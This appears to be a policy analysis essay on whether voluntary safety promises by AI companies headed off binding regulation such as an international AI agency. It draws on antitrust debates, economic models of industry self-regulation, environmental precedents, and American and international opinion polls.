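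Companies also had less official guidance than before. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors and did not replace them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, complained. A company can still ask the Justice Department to state in advance, in a business review letter, whether it expects to challenge a plan. ProMarket notes that medical suppliers received such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that a letter makes a later case much less likely but doesn't rule one out. In April 2026 the department's acting antitrust chief said he wanted to make sure companies weren't "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", as quoted in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

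On 12 September that year, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and the chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, backed him the same day. By 21 September, consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit shows that the companies' lawyers had reason to worry about legal risk, though it doesn't show that the companies did anything illegal.

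The two requests for protection differed in scope. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect only the sharing of information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Congress's annual defence bill now included it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Companies also asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

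Some of the fear about antitrust law was probably excessive. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room to coordinate on safety than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

A binding rule would solve much of the problem. If governments ordered every leading developer to wait, the companies would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with each other. So a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down has a good reason to want a regulator. An exemption would also let the companies coordinate, but it would leave more of the terms to them.

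### Does the Forum make an agency less likely?

The Forum might remove the easiest argument for an agency. Governments that would never agree on inspections might still agree on the need to collect warnings and write common tests. An agency could begin with that work and gain stronger powers later. But if companies are already doing the work through the Forum, a finance minister can reasonably ask why taxpayers should fund an agency to repeat it.

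The problem with this argument is that the Forum does this work for so few people. Governments outside the United States have no right to its warnings, so the case for an agency that would send them warnings is as strong as it was in 2023. The Forum's published record doesn't show any government abandoning plans for an agency because of the Forum, although officials could have lost interest without leaving a record.

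On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google, two other founders of the Forum, on a new standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that their model was FINRA, which regulates American brokers. US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the new AI body would have no government oversight.

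The companies responded to the Forum's limits by planning another private body. According to Stan, they had first wanted federal oversight, so the government's reluctance to provide it may explain the plan better than any wish to avoid regulation, even though the plan looks like private bodies crowding out public ones.

The more hopeful view is that the Forum is writing standards an agency would need anyway. There is decent evidence for this in the United States. The Forum has commented on draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's website carries a Forum summary of its ideas on sharing and reporting. The jailbreak ratings show how company work can reach government. Anthropic published an early draft of its own severity scale, developed with partner companies, before the Forum released one. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call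 DC needed?*, Anthropic and the White House were developing common benchmarks for jailbreaks in June 2026.

The international evidence is much weaker. The Forum held an event on aligning global standards at the Paris summit in February 2025, but all five public comments on its publications page respond to requests or drafts from the US government, not the UN or the European Union.

Members also use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who copy American models by training on their outputs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The companies have a commercial interest in stopping this, and perhaps a security interest too. But an agency that covered all the leading developers would need China to accept its standards, and China is unlikely to trust a body that helps American companies against Chinese ones. The agency could reuse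 the Forum's test methods, but it would probably have to put them through a process that gave China a say.

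## How can a voluntary promise head off a binding rule?

A voluntary promise can head off a binding rule if it satisfies the rule's supporters just enough that campaigning for more no longer seems worth it. Economists have modeled this formally since the 1990s. Experiments on environmental policy have found that people want less regulation when they learn that a whole industry has agreed to restrain itself, although other experiments found that company action can make a law more popular. The AI promises met several of the conditions in this research, but they never covered the whole industry, and the companies remained free to break them.

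### The price of satisfying the public

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett worked out the theory for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a 1998 working paper that the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000. They start from the effort it takes to win a regulation. Its supporters have to learn how a product harms them, find others who care, agree on a demand and then lobby for it. Companies can organise more easily because there are few of them and each knows roughly what a rule would cost. The model therefore sets their organising costs at zero, though they still pay for lobbying.

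The model has three stages:

1. Companies choose how much to restrain themselves, possibly not at all.
2. The public sees what the companies have done and decides whether to organise. If it does, both sides lobby, and the strictness of the resulting rule depends on how much each side spends.
3. Companies produce and sell under whatever restraints they now have.

Suppose a strict rule is worth 100 to the public and organising for it costs 30, for a net gain of 70. If the companies first adopt restraints worth 70, the public gains nothing by organising, so it doesn't organise and the strict rule is never adopted.

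Now suppose that organising costs 80. Organising for a treaty might cost that much, because campaigners would have to win over several governments, which would then have to agree with each other. After costs, the treaty is worth only 20 to the public, so restraints worth 20 are enough to head it off. Companies can therefore offer less to avoid a rule when it is harder to organise for.

| Cost of organising | Value of the rule after that cost | Restraint that heads it off | What companies would probably do |
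|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 95 | Fight the rule, since this much restraint may cost them as much as the rule would |
| 30 | 70 | 70 | Restrain themselves, if that is cheaper than a fight |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | Restrain themselves a little |
| 120 | Less than nothing | 0 | Nothing, because nobody is going to organise |

In the last row, the public is what Maxwell and colleagues call "blockaded". If an AI treaty was so hard to get that nobody would have seriously tried, the companies' promises can't have headed it off, and the companies must have made them for some other reason. So the strong form of the substitution claim requires that a treaty was hard to organise, but not so hard that nobody would have seriously tried.

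The example leaves out the risk that a campaign fails. If a campaign costs 30 and has a 50% chance of winning a rule worth 100, it is worth 20 on average, and restraints worth 20 would again be enough to head it off. The less likely a treaty seems to its supporters, the smaller the restraints needed to head it off, until the chance is so low that they wouldn't campaign anyway.

In the full model, the restraint is not an alternative to the rule. The public can keep what the companies have already done and campaign for more on top. Write V for the voluntary restraint, M for the extra restraint that a campaign would win, m for what each person would spend on lobbying, and f for each person's share of the organising cost. If U is the value a person puts on a given total amount of restraint, companies look for the smallest V at which

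U(V) = U(V + M) − m − f

At a lower V, the right-hand side is bigger and people organise. At this V, they are indifferent, and Maxwell and colleagues assume that they don't organise. The companies will choose this V only if it leaves them with at least as much profit as they would make by doing nothing voluntarily, lobbying against the rule and living with the result. If lobbying itself is expensive enough, companies can head off a rule even when organising is free (f = 0).

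Companies also struggle to organise, because each would prefer that its rivals restrain themselves while it benefits from the absence of a law. Maxwell and colleagues show that companies acting separately can still head off a rule, but in fewer cases than companies acting together. They succeed when a little restraint is enough to satisfy the public, because each company can then see that the effort will fail without its contribution.

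The US government did much of the coordinating among AI companies. In July 2023, the White House announced the same eight promises from seven companies at once, so none had to move first and hope the others would follow.

### When the public is no worse off

Maxwell and colleagues conclude that, under certain conditions, the public is better off when companies head off a rule with voluntary restraint than when they do nothing and the public fights for the rule, even though the rule might well have been stricter.

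In the simple example, the public ends up with 70 either way, from the restraint or from a rule worth 100 that cost 30 to win. In the full model, the public does slightly better because restraint improves its position if it does decide to campaign. The companies can't undo the cuts they have already made, so a new rule adds to them. The public is now partly satisfied and spends less on lobbying, while companies spend more because each further cut costs them more than the last. The new rule therefore adds less than it would have without the earlier cuts, but the difference is smaller than those cuts, so the voluntary cuts and the rule together achieve more than the rule would have alone.

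In an invented example, a campaign that starts after the companies have acted might end with protection worth 104 and cost only 28, leaving the public with 76. The companies have to match that to prevent the campaign, so the public gets 76 instead of the 70 it would have had if the industry had done nothing.

The most important condition is that companies cannot withdraw the restraint later. Maxwell and colleagues assume this, and say in a note that the restraint would otherwise have "no strategic effect". Their examples of binding restraint are a factory built around cleaner technology, a contract that gives an environmental group the right to dictate how a company logs a forest, and an advertising campaign that permanently ties a brand to good behaviour.

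The AI promises were much looser, since even the companies that signed in Seoul can rewrite their safety frameworks. On a strict reading of the model, such promises should not have headed off any binding rule, because a public that knew this would have discounted the promises and campaigned for a rule anyway.

There are two ways around this conclusion. A company may keep a promise because breaking it would be embarrassing or worry customers, in which case the promise binds to some degree. Or people may overestimate a promise, and then the result about welfare fails. Suppose that organising costs 80 and that the companies promise something that looks worth 20 but turns out to be worth 5. The public doesn't organise and loses 15.

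Overestimating a promise is a bigger danger with AI than with pollution. In the model, people can see the total damage, such as poor air quality in Los Angeles, even though they can't see what each factory emits. They have no similar measure of how well a company keeps a promise to test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. They may not learn that the tests were poor until something goes badly wrong.

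The result also holds only if one side's lobbying has little effect on how much influence the other side's next dollar buys. Maxwell and colleagues admit there is no theoretical reason to expect this effect to go in either direction, and they assume it is small. It might not be small if, for example, companies that make promises get invited to help draft the rules, and officials then listen less to everyone else.

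Even when all the conditions hold, "no worse off" is a fairly low standard. It means no worse off than after a lobbying contest, which the same paper shows produces weaker rules than would be best for society. Each member of a large public is tempted to leave the work to others, and the side that spends more gets less for each additional dollar. If organising costs 80, a public that gets restraints worth 20 is no worse off, even though a rule worth 100 was possible.

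The people in the model are also identical, whereas a treaty would affect people in countries whose governments have very different power over AI companies. A promise to the White House might satisfy Americans but do little for Kenyans, who would have gained more from a treaty. People could therefore be no worse off on average even if most of the world's population lost out.

Maxwell and colleagues conclude that governments should let companies coordinate on restraint, because this allows more useful self-regulation. This gives AI companies a decent argument for some protection from antitrust law, but only if they are bound by what they agree. They also warn governments against always making it easier for the public to organise. If organising becomes too easy, companies stop offering restraint and fight the rule instead, and both sides may end up worse off.

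The model is hard to test on AI because it can explain so many outcomes. The promises got stricter between Washington in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, which fits the model if a series of summits had made it easier for governments to organise. The accord of September 2026 then dropped risk thresholds, even though it followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents that presumably raised public concern. A defender could reply that an American administration hostile to regulation had made organising harder. That may be right, but if the model fits both stricter and looser promises, it doesn't tell us much about why companies made them.

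### The cost of waiting

Time plays no role in this model, because whether the public organises settles the matter. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, built a model that runs over time and includes boycotts as well as regulation. They found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

If companies restrain themselves, the government saves the cost of writing a rule, hiring inspectors and going to court. But a government that hopes for these savings has a reason to delay a rule, and a company that expects the delay has less reason to restrain itself quickly.

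Suppose that writing and enforcing a rule would cost a government 30, and that the harm from unregulated companies is 10 a year. If companies would restrain themselves within two years, the government is right to wait, because it loses 20 and saves 30. If they take five years, waiting costs 50. The government doesn't know in advance which case it is in, and companies can make encouraging announcements in the meantime. (The numbers are an illustration and don't come from the paper.)

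The most plausible harm from the AI promises is probably that they delayed binding rules. They could have done so without preventing a treaty, if officials thought it reasonable to see how the promises worked out first. Delay does more harm when the technology changes quickly. A two-year wait for better packaging rules does limited damage, but the models that companies released two years after July 2023 were far more capable than the ones officials had in mind when they accepted the promises.

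Egorov and Harstad also found that who benefits depends on whether there is an active regulator. Without one, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which is good for activists and bad for companies. With one, companies restrain themselves to prevent a law, and activism and self-regulation together help the companies and hurt the activists.

The AI case falls between the two. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, so companies faced an active regulator there, but no international regulator existed and it was still undecided whether one ever would. The companies also had little to fear from a boycott. The paper's results therefore apply better to the AI Act than to a proposed international agency.

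### Evidence from toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues also looked at whether companies restrain themselves when they expect a law. American companies cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although, according to the paper, the government didn't regulate them at the time.

The available information had changed. A 1986 law made companies report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989. Campaigners no longer had to collect this information themselves, so organising became easier, and the model predicts that companies would respond with more restraint.

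Maxwell and colleagues had no figures from before 1987, so they compared American states. They used membership of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a measure of the threat of regulation. States with more members per head had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with a reduction of about 5% of the average.

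Environmentalists may prefer to live in clean states. Maxwell and colleagues tried to correct for this by predicting membership from other facts about a state, including education and voting, and using the prediction in place of the real figure. This works only if education and voting affect pollution through membership alone. States with more graduates may also have newer factories, so the correction doesn't entirely remove the doubt.

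The EPA also ran a voluntary programme for the same 17 chemicals from 1991. The agency asked companies to cut emissions from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, with no penalty for ignoring the request. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that companies had to report. Maxwell and colleagues think the programme may have signalled that federal regulation was coming.

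This is reasonable evidence that companies do more when they feel threatened. But the substitution claim also requires that their restraint made a law less likely, and the paper doesn't test that. It has no data on dropped bills or abandoned campaigns. The case also differs from AI in an important way, because a law forced companies to publish their emissions, so everybody could see the voluntary cuts.

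### How a promise can make a law more likely

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, everyone knows what a rule would cost. In practice, legislators often don't, and companies tend to tell them that the rule would be ruinous. A company that already does what the rule would require can't say this very convincingly. Once several AI companies have tested their models for dangerous abilities and stayed in business, it is harder to argue that compulsory testing would destroy the industry.

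A promise can also teach people that there is a problem. Someone who had never thought about AI and biological weapons may start to worry on hearing that companies now test their models for that risk. Once a company makes a promise, people expect the company to keep it. If it doesn't and an accident follows, campaigners can point to the broken promise as well as the accident, which gives them a simple argument for a law.

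Companies may even want a binding rule, because a developer that spends money on safety tests is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, and a rule would make both pay. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, cite work by the economist Vincenzo Denicolò on companies that adopt stricter measures than the law requires in order to trigger tougher regulation and raise their rivals' costs.

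In Maxwell and colleagues' model, a stricter rule would give no company an advantage, because the companies are identical and nobody new can enter the market. In the AI industry, by contrast, some companies keep their models' weights secret while others publish them, and new developers appear all the time. A large company that already has a safety team could easily do better with a licensing rule than without it.

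A company that adopts a safety practice early would usually want a rule that matches what it already does, and has no reason to ask for a stricter one. So this mechanism can produce a law that requires every company to publish a safety framework, but it gives companies little reason to support inspectors with the power to stop a release.

Promises may also lead regulators to demand more from a company. Dana and Nadler mention research by Lyon and Maxwell which suggests this may happen to companies that "signal green", meaning those that show they care about the environment. If AI companies expect the same treatment, some will prefer to promise nothing.

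### What happened when researchers asked people

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary programmes reduce demand for regulation. They ran experiments with ordinary voters, activists and government officials, three groups that might press for environmental rules. The activists were affiliates of the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation organisation. The study of officials was also a pilot for CivicPulse, a survey panel of American local government leaders.

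The experiments tested how each group reacted to companies' voluntary environmental programmes, and in particular whether the share of an industry that had joined made a difference. Dana and Nadler report that an earlier version of the study covered six environmental issues, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. The voluntary programmes were modest compared with the government regulations.

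Even so, they made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effects were strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

The activists may have moved because they understand better than anyone how much effort and money a campaign takes, and so were ready to accept a decent offer. That would fit the economists' model well, although it is a little surprising that they moved at all, since one might expect committed people to be hard to satisfy.

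A law has two advantages over a voluntary programme. It can require more, and it can bind companies that refuse to join. Full participation mattered because it removes the second advantage. If half the industry stays out, the programme itself shows the need for a law.

How much a fall in support matters depends on its size and on where support began. A ten-point fall would turn a 55% majority into a 45% minority, but would still leave an 80% majority at 70%. Politicians don't simply follow majorities, so a fall among people who organise campaigns may matter more than the same fall among voters.

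The experiments measured what people said soon after learning about a programme. They don't show whether the effect would last for months or survive a scandal over a company's cheating. They also gave people clear information about participation, which hardly anyone has in real life. If CivicPulse's later panels are a guide, the officials ran towns and counties and had no power to negotiate a treaty.

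Dana and Nadler, by contrast, found in two studies that announcements of changed corporate practices can increase public support for legislation, although the effect depends on people's political orientation. They had set out two competing hypotheses, that people would think the private sector had the problem under control or that they would notice a problem in need of regulation. The research started from questions about particular companies. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* gives the example of whether McDonald's customers become more willing to ban cages for hens after the company stops buying eggs from caged hens.

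The two papers may not disagree. A decision by one company, such as McDonald's, leaves the rest of the industry untouched, so it works more like an endorsement than a solution. Malhotra and colleagues found their strongest effects when the whole industry had joined, which makes it easier to believe that the problem has gone away.

The studies also differed in the laws they covered. Dana and Nadler studied support for laws requiring the same practice that companies had adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues studied rules stricter than the voluntary programmes. A promise could plausibly make people more supportive of a law that copies it and less supportive of a stricter one. This would explain both results, though neither paper tests the two kinds of law side by side.

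If the same is true of AI, the promises could have made a law on safety testing more likely and an international inspectorate less likely. A survey that asked only whether people want AI "regulated" would not show this difference.

### Precedents in other industries

Companies have sometimes been open about wanting to head off regulation. Maxwell and colleagues quote an official of the American home appliance makers' association who said that the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government".

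They also quote a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 1995 that six large securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives to head off legal restrictions. Congress left most privately traded derivatives out of federal regulation in a 2000 law, and brought in broad rules only in 2010, after the financial crisis. The firms' promise appears to have helped delay regulation for fifteen years, though the Treasury and the chairman of the Federal Reserve also opposed regulation in the late 1990s and might well have won without the firms' help.

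A company can use a voluntary code to resist stricter demands. According to Maxwell and colleagues, Union Carbide cited the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme as a reason for refusing to adopt more stringent environmental practices. Those practices were also voluntary, so the programme helped the company avoid a tougher promise rather than a binding rule. AI companies could use their safety frameworks the same way, by citing them when asked to do more.

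European voluntary agreements on pollution were often stricter. Maxwell and colleagues note that companies commonly signed them with the government, which clearly threatened to regulate if the reductions didn't happen. None of the three AI texts contains such a threat.

An example closer to an AI treaty is the UN's attempt to write a code of conduct for transnational corporations. The UN set up a commission on these companies in 1974, partly because of revelations that the American company ITT had tried to keep Salvador Allende from power in Chile. Developing countries wanted a binding code, while industrial countries mostly wanted a voluntary one that also protected foreign investors. Negotiations continued until 1992, when governments gave up.

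In January 1999 Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a Global Compact to business leaders at Davos, and launched it in July 2000. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive supporting a list of principles on human rights, labour and the environment (the UN added a principle against corruption in 2004). It then reports on its progress. The UN can remove a company that doesn't report, but it doesn't inspect or fine companies.

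The code had failed over six years before Annan proposed the Compact, so the Compact did not directly replace it. The code failed because governments disagreed and because economic thinking had changed, as many developing countries had begun to compete for the investment they had once wanted to control.

Industrial countries adopted the OECD's voluntary guidelines for multinational enterprises in 1976, early enough that the guidelines may well have made those countries less interested in a binding code. But the governments that wrote the guidelines already had doubts about a binding code, so the guidelines could be a sign of low demand for one rather than a cause of it.

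The Compact could still have discouraged a second attempt. In 2003 a group of UN human rights experts approved draft norms for companies, but the governments they reported to declined to adopt them the following year. The Compact was well established by then, and opponents could point to it. But in 2014, in the Compact's fourteenth year, the UN Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiating a binding treaty. The United States and the council's EU members voted against it. The talks produced several drafts, but more than ten years later there was still no treaty.

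So a large voluntary programme did not end demand for binding rules, at least among developing countries. They lacked the consent of the countries where most of the companies had their headquarters. The case counts against the strong form of the substitution claim, since a treaty on corporate conduct failed both before and after the voluntary programme began. It provides less evidence about the weak form, because nobody knows whether the second attempt would have come sooner without the Compact.

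### How well the AI promises fit

The AI promises were modest and came from well-known companies, and Malhotra and colleagues suggest that such promises should head off a binding rule. Campaigning for an international agency was expensive. The White House also solved the coordination problem that makes it hard for companies to restrain themselves collectively.

The AI companies' promises fit the model less well on commitment, because a company could withdraw or reinterpret most of what it had promised. Reputation and consumer law may have made up for some of this, but neither binds a company nearly as firmly as owning a factory that can only run cleanly. If the promises did reduce demand for binding rules, people probably trusted them more than the model justifies.

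Another problem is that few people had heard of the White House commitments, whereas everyone in an experiment learns about the programme because the researchers describe it. Voters who had never heard of the commitments couldn't have changed their minds because of them. This suggests looking for an effect among officials, campaigners and diplomats, who had read the texts and in some cases helped to write them. Changes in voters' opinions on AI rules after 2023 are therefore only part of the evidence.

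Participation is the hardest condition to judge because it depends on whether one counts the American industry or the global one. In July 2023, the seven companies included nearly all the leading American developers, though not xAI, which was just starting. For an American legislator, that was fairly close to the full participation that had the strongest effects in the experiments. But a diplomat considering a treaty would have seen seven American companies and none from China.

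If people react to AI promises as they did to environmental ones, the 2023 promises should have weakened demand for an American law more than demand for a treaty, because a treaty's main appeal was that it could cover the countries and companies that had promised nothing.

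## Did demand for binding rules fall after the companies made their promises?

There is no clear sign that demand for binding rules fell. In 2026 most Americans still wanted compulsory rules for AI, and more than 20 political leaders asked UN members to consider an international institution. But pollsters asked different questions before and after July 2023, which makes their results hard to compare. Even if demand held steady, it might have grown without the companies' promises.

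### American polls in 2023 and 2026

YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters from 18 to 21 July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution about AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 82% didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI. The result serves as a baseline because few respondents can have heard of the promises, which seven companies made at the White House on the survey's last day.

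The 2026 figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The Annenberg centre is part of the University of Pennsylvania, and Verasight is a polling company that sponsored its own survey.

| Source | Dates of survey | Sample | Question, in short | Answers |
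|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Do you support a federal agency to regulate AI? | 56% yes, 14% no |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
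| AI Policy Institute | Same | Same | Should government or companies lead on safety standards? | 62% government, 24% companies |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Should the government be able to block a risky AI system? | 80% yes |
| Verasight | Same | Same | Whom do the rules that AI companies propose mainly serve? | 43% companies, 9% the public, 15% both equally, 33% not sure |

The 56% support for a federal agency in 2023 is not comparable to the 62% support for government-led standards in 2026, because the first question offered no alternative, while the second made people choose between government and companies.

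The AI Policy Institute did ask about people's general mood in both years. In 2023, 62% were concerned about AI and 21% were excited. In 2026, the figures were 56% and 18%. Sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 5 points, and the institute had changed its supplier of respondents, so the fall in concern may not be real. People can also worry less about AI and still want it regulated.

The institute wants more regulation, and some of its wording probably increased support for it. Its option for mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons, and 78% chose it, against 8% for no regulation. But the other two pollsters also found large majorities for government action. Annenberg found 65% in favor, including 53% of Republicans, whose party held the White House. Some of this support may be weakly held. In Verasight's survey, 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems,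 but the published answers to that question don't include "not sure". On the question about companies' motives, a third of respondents were unsure.

Voters also disliked federal pre-emption, in which a national law or policy overrides state laws. Only 16% of respondents in the institute's survey would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

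The most relevant evidence for the substitution claim comes from an AI Policy Institute poll on data centres. When voters had to choose between banning data centres in their area and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. Only 38% did when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety standards. Voters may have liked the ban no less, but liked the second alternative more than the first. A company promise could draw support away from a treaty in the same way. But the standards in this question were mandatory, and people who distrust tech executives may not give much credit to a promise.

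International action was less popular than domestic rules. In the same survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. Coordinating with allies would also leave out China.

Americans don't seem to object to binding international institutions on principle. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that 74% of 1,202 adults wanted their government to work for a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce the ban. Respondents had read a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides, so the result reflects considered opinion better than most polls do. But the treaty covers only weapons, and people may be much less willing to accept inspections of an American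 chatbot company.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Axios cites a KPMG study from February 2023 in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. After the Paris summit of February 2025, majorities of 55% to 73% in seven EU countries put effective regulation ahead of encouraging AI development, according to YouGov's *European Political Monthly*. The two surveys asked different things, so they don't show a trend either.

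### An experiment in seven countries

Polls usually ask about one policy at a time, which makes it hard to tell which parts of it people like. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) avoided this problem with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

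Each person went through these steps:

1. They read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare.
2. They saw two proposed regulations side by side. Each aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.
3. They chose one proposal and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.
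4. They did this for three pairs on each topic, or nine pairs in all.

A computer assigned the features at random, so proposals from governments and firms were, on average, alike in every other respect. If people chose the government proposals more often, it must be because governments wrote them. The effects below are percentage-point changes in the chance that people chose a proposal.

| Change to the proposal | All topics | Workplace | Policing | Warfare |
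|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +12.5 | +12.1 | +11.8 | +13.7 |
| Technology firms instead of government | −2.9 | −0.6 | −4.6 | −3.4 |
| International instead of national | +2.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The purpose of a rule mattered to people about four times as much as who wrote it or where it applied. In the workplace, the difference between rules written by firms and rules written by government was too small to distinguish from chance.

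Because the effects roughly add up, they can be combined to estimate that people would choose a national safety rule written by technology firms about 53% of the time, and an international safety rule written by governments about 59% of the time. Moving from the first to the second, which is loosely the step from the White House commitments to a treaty, raises that share by only 6 points. Companies can offer safety too, so a promise that people believed could give them most of what they wanted. This makes the middle form of the substitution claim, that promises lowered demand for binding rules, a little more plausible.

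But in this experiment, "technology firms" are the ones who develop the regulation, so respondents may well have imagined a compulsory rule that companies had drafted. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't compare a voluntary promise with a law, so the 2.9 points don't measure how much people value legal force.

Many people also seem to have formed their opinions as they went through the topics. The preference for government over firms works out to only about half a point in the first topic they saw, and it was 3 to 4 points stronger in the later ones.

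The differences between countries matter more for a treaty than the averages, because public support for international rules was weakest in the two countries whose consent a treaty would need most. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. The Chinese result is hard to attribute to company promises, because most of the promises came from foreign companies. The American result could partly reflect the promises, but a 2025 experiment can't show whether Americans supported international rules more strongly before July 2023.

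People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly had a stronger preference for government over firms than everyone else, as did well-paid professionals with a lot of education. If the promises had reassured people, the best informed might be expected to be the most relaxed, so this is evidence against the middle form. It is weak evidence, though, because someone can recognise a deepfake without having heard of the White House commitments. Lundgren and Tallberg also found no significant link between trust in technology firms and overall support for regulating AI.

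### Wanting a treaty and campaigning for one

A person can favour a treaty and do nothing about it. Suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 550 support an AI treaty and 260 oppose it, but only 10 of the supporters and 20 of the opponents would change their vote over it. A politician who backs the treaty would please a majority and lose votes. (The last two numbers are invented.)

In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, companies prevent a rule by making the public less willing to organise, which they can do without changing anyone's opinion. The promises could therefore have reduced pressure for a treaty without changing any of the poll results in the table.

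There are some signs that AI regulation has been more a preference than a priority. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of having somebody monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who did pick an option, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a public-private one.

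So people were much surer that they wanted oversight than about who should provide it. A campaign for an international agency would start with plenty of sympathy but would still have to explain why an agency is the answer. People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose the multinational partnership, which would help the campaign.

AI may also have given voters little reason to choose one party over the other. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the highest share for any of the eight. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, which suggests many of them didn't yet consider it a main issue.

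### What campaigners and governments asked for

Campaigners had already decided to press for rules, and they had usually read the promises. If the promises had reduced pressure on companies, some campaigners might have mentioned them as a reason to wait. The main appeals described below contain no such argument.

Soon after the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior public figures, warned that the AI industry "cannot be left to self-regulate".

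In September 2025, two years after the White House commitments, another campaign used company promises as an argument for a treaty. More than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines", things that AI must never do. The group included ten Nobel laureates and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Possible red lines included letting AI launch nuclear weapons and releasing hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

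The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) wanted its red lines to build on "existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments", as quoted in Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. CoinGeek reported that the campaign's website also cited the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as evidence that red lines were feasible. But the organisers insisted that only an international agreement could ensure that companies develop AI safely.

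Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* notes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, had backed the 2023 statement on AI risk but did not endorse the red lines letter. Both men led companies that had made voluntary promises, so this is very weak evidence about whether independent campaigners lost interest in binding rules after those promises.

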